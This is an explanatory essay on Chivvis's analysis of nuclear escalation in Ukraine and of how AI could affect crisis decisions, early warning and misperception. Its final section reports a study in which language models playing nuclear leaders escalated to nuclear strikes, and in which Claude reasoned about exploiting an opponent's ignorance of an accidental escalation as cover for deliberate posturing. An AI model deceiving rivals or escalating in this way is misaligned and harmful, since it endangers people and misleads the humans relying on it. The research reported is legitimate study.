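# Christopher Chivvis on artificial intelligence, nuclear escalation and crisis stability

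## What Chivvis has written on AI and on nuclear escalation

Christopher S. Chivvis is a foreign policy analyst who directs the American Statecraft Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He has written about how Russia's war in Ukraine could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons and, separately, about how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the way governments make decisions in a crisis. His main text on AI, written with Jennifer Kavanagh, is about an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and does not mention nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear strategy increasingly ask whether AI makes a crisis between nuclear-armed states more or less likely to end in nuclear use. Chivvis does not ask this directly, but his work on both subjects is relevant to it.

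Chivvis's background is in intelligence and policy analysis, not computing. The Carnegie Endowment's staff profile, *Christopher S. Chivvis*, lists earlier posts in the Defense Department and as deputy head of the international security program at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Chivvis then became national intelligence officer for Europe at the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. The Economist's *Do Russia’s military setbacks increase the risk of nuclear conflict?* dates that post to 2018–2021, so it ended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

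### Terms

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will be fatal. Two rivals that keep their missiles on submarines come close to it, because submarines are hard to find and each side could still retaliate after an attack. If both keep their missiles in a few known silos, whoever fires first may disarm the other, so each has a reason to attack quickly.

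Strategic stability is a broader condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to attack first or to race for arms. *US NATO Russian Strategic Stability in Ukraine* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, therefore examines both crisis stability and arms race stability. One can change without the other. For example, a new missile defence system might have no effect on a current crisis but still push the other side into building warheads for a decade.

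In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows more violent because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended or foresaw. Suppose one country bombs a radar to protect its aircraft, but the radar's owner also uses it to watch for incoming missiles. The owner may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. CNA also distinguishes horizontal escalation, which carries a war into new places, from vertical escalation, which makes it more intense.

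Satellites, radars and analysts provide early warning of a possible missile attack. According to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, American satellites track a missile while its engines burn, and radars detect it independently once it comes over the horizon. NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace defence command, then considers both sets of data alongside the political situation and passes its assessment up the chain to leaders, who have minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

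Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warning, make decisions and send orders. NC3 includes warning satellites and the radio links that carry launch orders to submarines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems in the American version. These systems have to let authorised orders through and prevent unauthorised or accidental launches.

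A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it happens. In the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discuss a case that shows how ambiguous the phrase can be. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, described a missile that homes in on enemy radars. Normally the pilot detects a radar, locks the missile onto it and fires. In another mode, the pilot fires before detecting any radar, and the missile loiters until one switches on. A person decides to fire in both cases, but in the second nobody approves the particular target.

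### How the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear

*How Does This End?*, published on 3 March 2022, a week into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is the fullest statement of Chivvis's view of nuclear escalation. Chivvis (2022) saw only two ways for the war to end. Either it would keep escalating, possibly across the nuclear threshold, or a defeated Ukraine would have to accept a bitter peace that the United States and many of its allies would find very hard to accept. Chivvis based this on experience in intelligence and on scores of war games that the United States and its allies had run since Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014.

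In that article, a series of moves leads to nuclear use, and each makes sense to the side that makes it. Russia takes Kyiv and installs a puppet government. Western governments, disgusted, arm a Ukrainian insurgency. If the insurgency works, Moscow becomes more willing to attack the insurgents' safe havens on NATO territory, most likely with irregular forces such as the Wagner Group, and a wider war between NATO and Russia follows. Or the insurgents inflict such heavy losses on the Russian army that Vladimir Putin begins to lose the Russian elites on whom his power depends, while Ukrainian forces carry the fight into Belarus and Russia. In both cases, Putin comes to think his regime is in danger. Chivvis wrote that the games made it clear Putin would probably use a nuclear weapon in that position. It is hard to know which event would frighten him enough. A large NATO army entering Russia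 would certainly do it, and trouble at home caused by defeat in Ukraine might.

The war games Chivvis had run after 2014 suggested that Russia's first nuclear move would be a sudden test, or a high-altitude detonation that would knock out the electricity grid over a Ukrainian or even a NATO city. When he wrote, commentators were mostly discussing a small weapon fired at a military target, such as an airfield, to scare the West into backing down. The best American response in the games was to answer in kind against a target of similar value, then hold back and turn to diplomacy. In most games Russia struck a second time anyway. In some games the escalation stopped there, but only where both sides had a political way out and Moscow and Washington could still talk. In all the others, Chivvis wrote, "the world is basically destroyed".

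Because few of the games went well, Chivvis advised Washington to stay out of the fighting, resist calls for a no-fly zone and, if Russia imposed a puppet government, hold its allies to restraint and not fight on through an insurgency. He acknowledged that this would mean compromising on Ukraine's right to be free of foreign rule, and accepting a larger military build-up along NATO's border and higher American defence spending at the expense of domestic programs. He judged all of this better than a world in which two nuclear powers had used their weapons on each other and other countries were rushing to get their own.

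War games are a weak basis for probabilities because they record what informed players did in a role. The article also leaves out how many games ended well and who played the Russians. Its forecast went wrong at the first step. Kyiv did not fall, Russia installed no puppet government, and the war went on for years without a nuclear detonation, which matched neither of the two endings the article described. This outcome does little to support or undermine the claim that Putin would probably go nuclear if the regime were in danger, which remains untested.

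Chivvis returned to the subject in a Guardian column, *The World Must Reject Russia's Nuclear Posturing – But Not Ignore the Danger*. The Carnegie Endowment's listing summarises his argument that the closer NATO draws to Ukraine, the more Putin will brandish nuclear weapons, and the greater the risk of their use. On this view, the threats are meant to intimidate, but they also reflect a real danger, so a government that learns to dismiss them may not notice when Russia is prepared to carry them out.

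### The objection that caution rewards threats

Analysts at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the first year of the war. Chatham House's *Outlook and recommendations* (2023) does not name Chivvis, but it attacks the kind of restraint he had recommended. It accepts that the chance of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine is above zero, but argues that Western governments had let Russia persuade them to avoid escalation almost whatever the consequences, instead of managing it. In its account, Russian officials could then steer Western policy just by mentioning escalation. As a result, too few weapons arrived, and only just in time, which prolonged the war, mostly to Ukraine's detriment.

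According to Chatham House, Russia escalated when its own war aims seemed to call for it, not in response to each new delivery of Western arms. If that is right, holding back does not improve safety and may even reduce it, because a country that gets its way by nuclear threats teaches others that such threats work, and more of them will want the weapons. Chatham House therefore argues that Western leaders should stop announcing what they will not do. It singles out President Macron, whose remarks in October 2022 signalled that a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine would bring no nuclear response, and compares them to the assurances before the invasion that the West would not respond with force. It wants blunt public warnings instead, aimed at the personal interests of Putin and senior Russian commanders.

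Chivvis's 2022 article came out a year earlier, so it cannot be a reply, but it contains part of an answer. It recommends restraint during escalation, before any nuclear use. Once Russia has used a nuclear weapon, the article favours a response in kind, which is harsher than anything Macron had signalled and fits Chatham House's wish not to reassure Moscow. Chivvis and Chatham House both fear the spread of nuclear weapons, but Chivvis expects it to follow from their use, and Chatham House from successful threats to use them. The title of the Guardian column calls for rejecting the posturing as well as taking the danger seriously, which suggests that Chivvis saw some force in the objection.

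Chivvis and Chatham House disagree about whether Western pressure can push Russia to use nuclear weapons. Events since 2022 support Chatham House on the supply of arms, since Western deliveries grew heavier and no nuclear strike followed. But Chivvis was warning about a more extreme case, a threat to the regime itself, and here Chatham House partly agrees with him. It expects pressure inside Russia for nuclear use to build if the country's military, political and economic campaigns all appear to be failing. The absence of a nuclear strike while aid rose slowly and the Kremlin remained secure is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if the regime were in danger.

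### The Taiwan workshop

Chivvis's work on AI began from a different crisis, an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought together technology and regional experts to consider what AI would add to the American side's problems. Kavanagh was a senior fellow in the program that Chivvis directs.

The organisers introduced AI in several forms as the scenario unfolded. They offered the experts a hypothetical decision-support system, an AI assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain their likely consequences but would leave the decision to people. They raised the possibility of a fake video showing Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, and considered how the American public and Congress would react. They also posited intelligence that China had embedded an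 AI system deep in its own decision-making and taken humans out of the loop.

Chivvis and Kavanagh examined how AI might affect the speed of decisions, misperception (a wrong reading of a rival's intentions or capabilities), groupthink and bureaucratic politics. They concluded that AI could slow decisions as well as speed them up, make misperception worse, and either break up groupthink or deepen it.

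The finding on bureaucratic politics, which gets less attention than the others, is that an AI system reflects the assumptions of the people who build it, so an assistant from the Defense Department might recommend different actions than one from another agency. The agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems, and if the Defense Department owns the most powerful one, military views may weigh more heavily in a crisis. This argument rests more on budgets than on how the experts behaved, and it is somewhat at odds with the same article's remark that commercial firms, not governments, lead in AI. An agency that buys its model from a company still chooses the data and instructions that go into it, but it has less of an advantage over another agency that buys the same model.

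*Is AI the Future of National Security?* (Chivvis, 2024), Carnegie's page for a short video about the project, calls the exercise a simulation, but the article describes a looser discussion built around a scenario. The article does not say how many experts took part. There was no control group facing the same blockade without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the experts' hesitation came from the AI and how much from the prospect of war with China. The experts were also reacting to a description of a hypothetical assistant. A working system might have quickly won their trust by answering their questions well, or lost it with its first obvious mistake. The one experimental result in the article, on how people respond when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon kills by accident, comes from separate research by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg. Chivvis and Kavanagh call their work an initial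 survey, which seems about right, since it can show that knowledgeable people find a mechanism plausible but not how often or how strongly it would operate.

### The missing link between the two

Chivvis does not appear to have published anything on AI in early warning or NC3. He comes closest in two remarks in the 2025 interview with Kahl. He said that most people would want a human being, not an AI, to decide whether to go to war, "no matter how smart that AI is". When Kahl brought up the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, Chivvis called it a step in the right direction compared with having no agreement. He did not explain in either remark how AI might make nuclear use more likely.

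Any such account that draws on Chivvis is therefore an inference. The most natural one starts from the war games that ended without catastrophe. Those outcomes depended on open lines between Moscow and Washington and on each side seeing a way out that the other would accept, so each had to read the other more or less correctly. The Taiwan workshop examined how officials read an adversary when they cannot tell whether a video is genuine or whether a person or a machine ordered the other side's last move. If AI makes signals harder to trust, it weakens the conditions that made the better outcomes possible. This is a large inferential step, though, because the games centered on a Russian leader afraid of losing power, while the workshop looked at American advisers deciding how far to believe the information they had.

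## Whether AI speeds up or slows down a crisis decision

Defence officials usually promote military AI as a way to decide faster. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, argued in November 2023 that it would help commanders make quicker and more accurate decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh quote her and partly agree, because software that sorts information and spots trends in large datasets could save analysts time. But their Taiwan workshop also revealed several ways AI could slow leaders' decisions.

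### Why leaders might take longer

An AI system that sifts data also produces more of it. Somebody has to check each summary, forecast and proposed option and combine it with the other information available. When the organisers offered the experts the hypothetical assistant, the experts immediately asked about the system behind it. They wanted to know why it recommended a course of action before trusting it, and to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. The assistant therefore added another source of advice without replacing any step in the discussion, and the experts had to spend time deciding how far to trust it.

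Faked evidence gives officials more to check. Officials faced with the workshop's false video of the Taiwanese president's arrest would have to find out whether it was genuine. In the meantime, members of the public might believe it and demand a tougher response, and proof that it was fake could come too late to calm them. Officials might also stop to ask whether a person or a machine had chosen China's last move. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect all this to delay decisions, but the video could also speed them up, because public anger gives a government a reason to act before it has finished checking.

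Similar fakes have since appeared in a real war. Shortly after the United States struck Iran in early 2026, videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln spread online, and one user on X claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. US Central Command denied that the ship had been hit. This was fairly easy to check because the Navy knows the condition of its own ships. Washington would find it harder to establish what had happened to a foreign president on a blockaded island. In August 2026, Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations forces, said that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, and that this would make it harder for the United States to unite behind a response to an attack (Defense One, 2026).

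The main drawback of delay is lost initiative. If American leaders are still authenticating and debating while China acts, they may always be one step behind. But delay also gives them time to question their assumptions. An AI assistant could suggest unusual ideas, argue against the plan everyone prefers, or point out a major alternative the group had overlooked. It could also counter anchoring bias, the tendency to fixate on the first option presented, and recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the extra time might be worth it if it led to better decisions.

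A longer list of options does not always improve a decision, though. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin describe an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, 27.6% did. When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. Officials with real responsibility may choose differently from members of the public answering a survey, but an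 AI assistant that lists every military option could have the same effect on a cabinet.

The delay may also shrink as officials get used to the tools. The workshop's experts had questions about the AI assistant because it was unfamiliar to them. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on training partly so that officials can use such systems quickly when time is short. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that by June 2026 the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Some of the officials who would handle a Taiwan crisis today therefore have experience that the 2024 participants probably lacked.

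### Why leaders might have less time

Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons worry about the opposite effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) surveyed work published on the subject since 2022 and found that the prevailing view was negative, largely because of fears of escalation, especially accidental or inadvertent escalation. Lin gathered the works with a chatbot search and excluded those presenting the US military's own views, so this is a rough picture of opinion among outside commentators.

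In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focus mainly on AI outside nuclear forces. They argue that if AI lets one side find targets and coordinate attacks sooner, the other side has less time to work out what is happening and respond. Commanders and political leaders then feel pressure to react faster, and they make more mistakes. Even people who fully understand how a system works may not have time to check its output before acting on it.

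A conventional battle can create a risk of nuclear escalation when the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. For example, a country that loses an early-warning satellite to an AI-assisted cyberattack may respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

The political scientist James Johnson has examined this kind of inadvertent escalation in detail. SIPRI cites his 2022 article to explain how faulty information, a conventional strike that happens to damage nuclear forces, or a malfunctioning warning system could lead to nuclear use. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article about AI and theories of deterrence, cites Johnson's 2023 work for the claim that automated threat detection and shorter decision times make miscalculation and inadvertent escalation more likely.

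The danger of time pressure depends on each country's forces. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that they can fire on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and France has no policy of launching on warning. SIPRI expects these arrangements to reduce the risk, because they leave more time to discover a false belief. Geography can increase the risk, because missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan travel a short distance, which leaves little time for a decision whatever software either side uses.

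Slovic and Lin warn of faster escalation and of a flood of information, in which warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. They argue that accurate information can also do harm. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation. The official then has a new decision to make but knows no more about why the launchers moved.

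### AI in early warning

The time an American president would have to respond to a nuclear attack shrank long before AI. Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union would have attacked with slow bombers whose crews could be recalled. Radar stations across the Canadian Arctic, Greenland and Iceland were meant to give the president an hour or more of warning, as Ross Andersen recounts in the Atlantic article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (2023). Missiles eliminated most of that warning time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* puts the time for a decision to launch on warning at "mere minutes", though leaders may have days or weeks in other situations.

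AI could help by interpreting sensor data sooner. When a satellite records a bright heat source, for example, software can compare it with patterns learned from earlier launches, fires and reflections. The software then gives a classification, such as "ballistic missile launch", with a confidence level of perhaps 97%, and officers have to judge whether to believe it.

The confidence level is easy to misread because it indicates how closely the signal resembles launches in the training data, which cannot include a real nuclear missile attack because there has never been one. It also doesn't show what the other side intends. SIPRI notes that AI may be very good at predicting things governed by physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but much worse at inferring intentions from actions.

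The best-known false alarm happened in 1983, when the Soviet warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring the computers that sifted satellite data for signs of a launch. He had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right. Ramirez explains in a Times of Israel blog post that reflected sunlight had caused the false reading. If Petrov had passed on the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had reason to retaliate, according to the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025).

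Oko did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about automated warning in general. It involved only one officer on one night, and another officer might have trusted the computer, so it does not prove that people are safer than machines, though it is often told that way. Better software might also have recognised the reflection and never raised the alarm. The case does show that a warning system can fail in a way its designers did not expect, and that it helps to have someone who is free to disbelieve it.

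Some arithmetic shows why disbelief can be reasonable even when the system is very accurate. The figures here are invented for illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the situations where there is no attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

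If *p* is 1 in 10,000 in calm times, a million such situations include 100 real attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900, so 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9%, are genuine. If a crisis raises *p* to 1 in 100, a million situations include 10,000 real attacks. The same system detects 9,900 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so an alarm is now 91% likely to be genuine.

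Most of the difference therefore comes from what leaders believed before the alarm. If a tense cabinet puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, it will think an alarm means a 91% chance of attack when the real chance is 9%. A crisis can also make the system less reliable, because there may be more aircraft and conventional missiles for it to misread. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1%, an alarm means only a 50% chance of attack, even using the cabinet's estimate of 1 in 100.

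In calm times, an alarm from a second system with the same error rates raises the chance of a real attack from 9% to 99%, but only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. If the same AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could produce both alarms, and the second would add little. Waiting for separate confirmation also uses up some of the few minutes available.

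### The case that AI could make warning safer

Some specialists think that AI could make nuclear war less likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published by War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre (2024) warn that misusing AI in nuclear command and control could have "world-ending effects", but argue that using it well could improve early warning and make it easier for a country's forces to survive an attack and retaliate. Both would give leaders less reason to rush. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for Chatham House, Marion Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand its risks better.

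Two years later, Scharre and Depp found that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The hoped-for gains in early warning are therefore still mostly a proposal, but AI is already influencing the reports and plans that leaders would rely on in the days before any missile warning.

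In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the pessimists and the optimists could both be right at different times. When a technology is new and fashionable, people tend to overestimate how well it works, so they check it too little. Later it may improve faster than its reputation, and people trust it less than they should. The aim is for trust to match performance. This pattern could also explain some of the disagreement about speed, though Horowitz does not apply it that way. Officials will act quickly on a system's advice if they trust it too much and spend time on unnecessary checks if they trust it too little.

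Horowitz expects confidence in second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, to be the main influence on governments. A country that is sure it could retaliate can wait and has little reason to take risks with AI, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may automate more. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz acknowledges there is not yet enough evidence to test such predictions for AI.

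### Whether the two claims conflict

The two claims are partly about different things. SIPRI and Johnson focus mostly on how much time events leave for a decision, and Chivvis and Kavanagh on how much time leaders need to make one. AI could reduce the time available and increase the time needed in the same crisis. For example, a cabinet might want two days to authenticate a video and question its AI assistant, but have only one because operations at sea were moving faster.

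The two claims also mostly apply at different levels. A blockade of Taiwan could last for weeks, so the president's advisers would have time for the kind of questions the workshop's experts asked, but an officer looking at a missile alarm would not. Where the levels are separate, both claims can be true, and the arguments for slower deliberation are of little use in deciding how to run a warning centre.

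SIPRI warns that decision-support systems could push people to react faster, including at the strategic level, whereas the workshop suggests that senior leaders would stop to question the systems. Neither has measured the effect on speed. SIPRI reasoned about likely effects, and the workshop had neither a working assistant nor a control group.

An incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, shows how the two effects can combine. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that a report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to the fullest summary of their account, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked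 a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

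CNN relied on four unnamed sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war", and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. If the account is accurate, AI helped a false claim move quickly towards military action, and people stopped it by taking the time to check. But they did so later than the experts at the workshop, who knew that their advice came from an AI system and questioned it at once. The report on the Chinese ship looked like any other, so its readers had no obvious reason to ask how a chatbot had reached its conclusion.

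## How AI could lead nuclear rivals to misread each other

Officials caught the mistake about the Chinese ship by going back to the underlying intelligence, but they have no comparable way to check what a rival government intends. Chivvis and Kavanagh explain how AI could make misperception worse, though many expect it to help because it can sort through more information than people can.

Chivvis and Kavanagh start from the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that people tend to see others' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are. If a pilot strays across a border because of a navigation error, for example, the government on the other side may assume that the rival government ordered it. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that widespread overconfidence in AI could strengthen this tendency.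 Officials who believe that a rival's system rarely makes mistakes may take a malfunction for a deliberate move and retaliate, escalating the crisis even though both sides wanted to avoid a conflict.

The least certain part of this argument is that trust in AI would lead officials to blame China. Officials may think highly of their own AI but not of China's, and anyone who has seen a chatbot invent facts may suspect a malfunction first.

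### A rival with no human in the loop

The hardest case in the Taiwan workshop was the supposed intelligence that China had taken people out of the loop. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that a government might do this, and make it known, as a form of hands-tying, which means making a threat credible by removing one's own ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, if a machine will respond to a certain American move regardless of how Chinese leaders feel at the time, Washington cannot hope that they will lose their nerve.

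The experts found it very difficult to interpret China's intentions in this case because they could not tell whether a person or an AI had chosen its moves. Suppose an unmanned Chinese vessel fires on an American supply ship. Chinese leaders may have ordered the shot to show that they will enforce the blockade. Or they may have set a rule weeks earlier, which the supply ship broke, and nobody in Beijing chose the moment to fire. Or the software may have mistaken the ship for something else. The shot would look the same in all three cases, but the best response would differ. Washington might answer an order from Beijing with a show of firmness or an offer of talks. If its ship had broken a rule, Washington would do better to find out what the rule is and keep its ships clear. If the software had made an error, Washington would do best to wait for an explanation.

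China could also misread American signals. If Washington held its ships back to show restraint, a Chinese official might understand the gesture, but an AI system that tracked only the number of ships in the area might not detect it. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore recommend teaching officials about rivals' AI systems as well as their own. Similarly, *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that information about AI capabilities will influence how states manage escalation.

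The confusion is also a problem for the country that commits itself to an automated response, because the threat works only if its rival knows about it. China would have to convince Washington that the system existed, that nobody could override it and that a particular action would set it off. Unless Washington knew the trigger, it wouldn't know what to avoid.

### Whether automated threats are more effective

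Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) tested hands-tying under much clearer conditions. *Delegating Destruction* describes their three survey experiments in Britain about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, humans decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is switched on.

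In the two public surveys, each person read one version. The first survey stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the second left that sentence out. In the third survey, Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from those about the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down | Expected risk of accidental nuclear use |
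|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both versions | Higher: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points | No significant difference |

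Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the results for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* in August 2026. They call the changes "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge some inconsistency. They report that the public's belief rose by over 13 points, a little more than the 12.3 in the first survey. Their figure probably comes from the second survey, because they describe a sample of more than 1,000.

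In the public surveys, automation made the threat more believable, which supports the idea behind hands-tying. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry out the threat, so something else must have influenced them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of that estimate, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

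The surveys also removed the main practical difficulty. Respondents knew that the system was on and what would trigger it, while the workshop's experts had to guess. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a government would struggle to prove it had automated its launch decisions. It would be unlikely to share the source code, in case an enemy found a weakness, and if such threats bring an advantage, governments have a reason to bluff. They argue that an opponent who sees a reasonable chance that the system is real may still consider backing down. The Taiwan workshop suggests that this doubt would also make the threatening country's other moves harder to interpret.

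Hands-tying also removes the political way out that the better outcomes in Chivvis's Ukraine war games depended on. A leader who really has handed over the decision cannot offer a way out once the other side does something that triggers the response. The other side may well do so, because between 42% and 47% of respondents in the first survey still supported using force against the Russian troops.

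### Whether it matters that a machine is deciding

Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) as evidence that people read a rival AI's behaviour as intentional. Chivvis and Kavanagh report that participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved, but they give no figures for the size of the effect.

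The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Chivvis and Kavanagh draw. If participants knew that the deaths were accidental, it suggests that a machine's mistake may provoke a harsher response than a person's, but not that people would take it for a deliberate move. Chivvis and Kavanagh themselves explain the result by saying that participants were less forgiving of a machine's error.

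Being less forgiving may make some sense, because a government that removes people from the loop has chosen to risk a malfunction, and a rival might want to strike it as punishment. But the punished government could not easily tell such a strike from the start of a war.

The British MPs, by contrast, became more cautious when a machine was in control. Timing may explain the difference. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment, the Americans were already dead, while the MPs could still avoid a nuclear strike by holding back. People may be careful not to provoke a machine but angrier once it has done harm.

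Another study, by the researcher Christopher Whyte, also found caution. According to VCU, an American university, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, comparing crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool and with AI that could make decisions itself. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. The AI appears to have belonged to the participants' own side, so the study does not show how they would judge a rival's AI.

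The British surveys also bear on whether people trust AI too much to suspect a malfunction. Contrary to Chivvis and Kavanagh's argument, members of the public expected more accidents from the automated system. MPs expected about the same number from both, perhaps because they assumed a government would test the automated system thoroughly before using it. If officials generally think this way, they might be slower than the public to blame a malfunction. But the surveys did not test whether people would recognise an accident in the middle of a crisis, which is different from expecting accidents in general.

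### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The experiments above tested how people respond to AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London instead had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. He used three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

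In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

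Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The lowest nuclear-level action was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The program reported the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced. This is close to the situation Chivvis and Kavanagh described, in which one side sees a rival's move but can't tell whether anyone intended it.

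In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini near the deadline and chose several nuclear strikes limited to military targets. An accident turned them into an all-out attack. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation, because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. Models also exploited their own accidents. Claude wrote in its reasoning that its opponent did not know an earlier escalation had been accidental, and that this could be cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A real government might also choose not to admit a malfunction that had frightened its enemy, which would make the mistake harder to clear up.

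According to Payne, tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited in scale, occurred in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

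The 95% figure probably overstates how often weapons went off. Payne counted every game in which a model reached the step for a limited nuclear strike or a higher one. Two of the higher steps, a threat against major cities and a final warning, do not involve firing anything.

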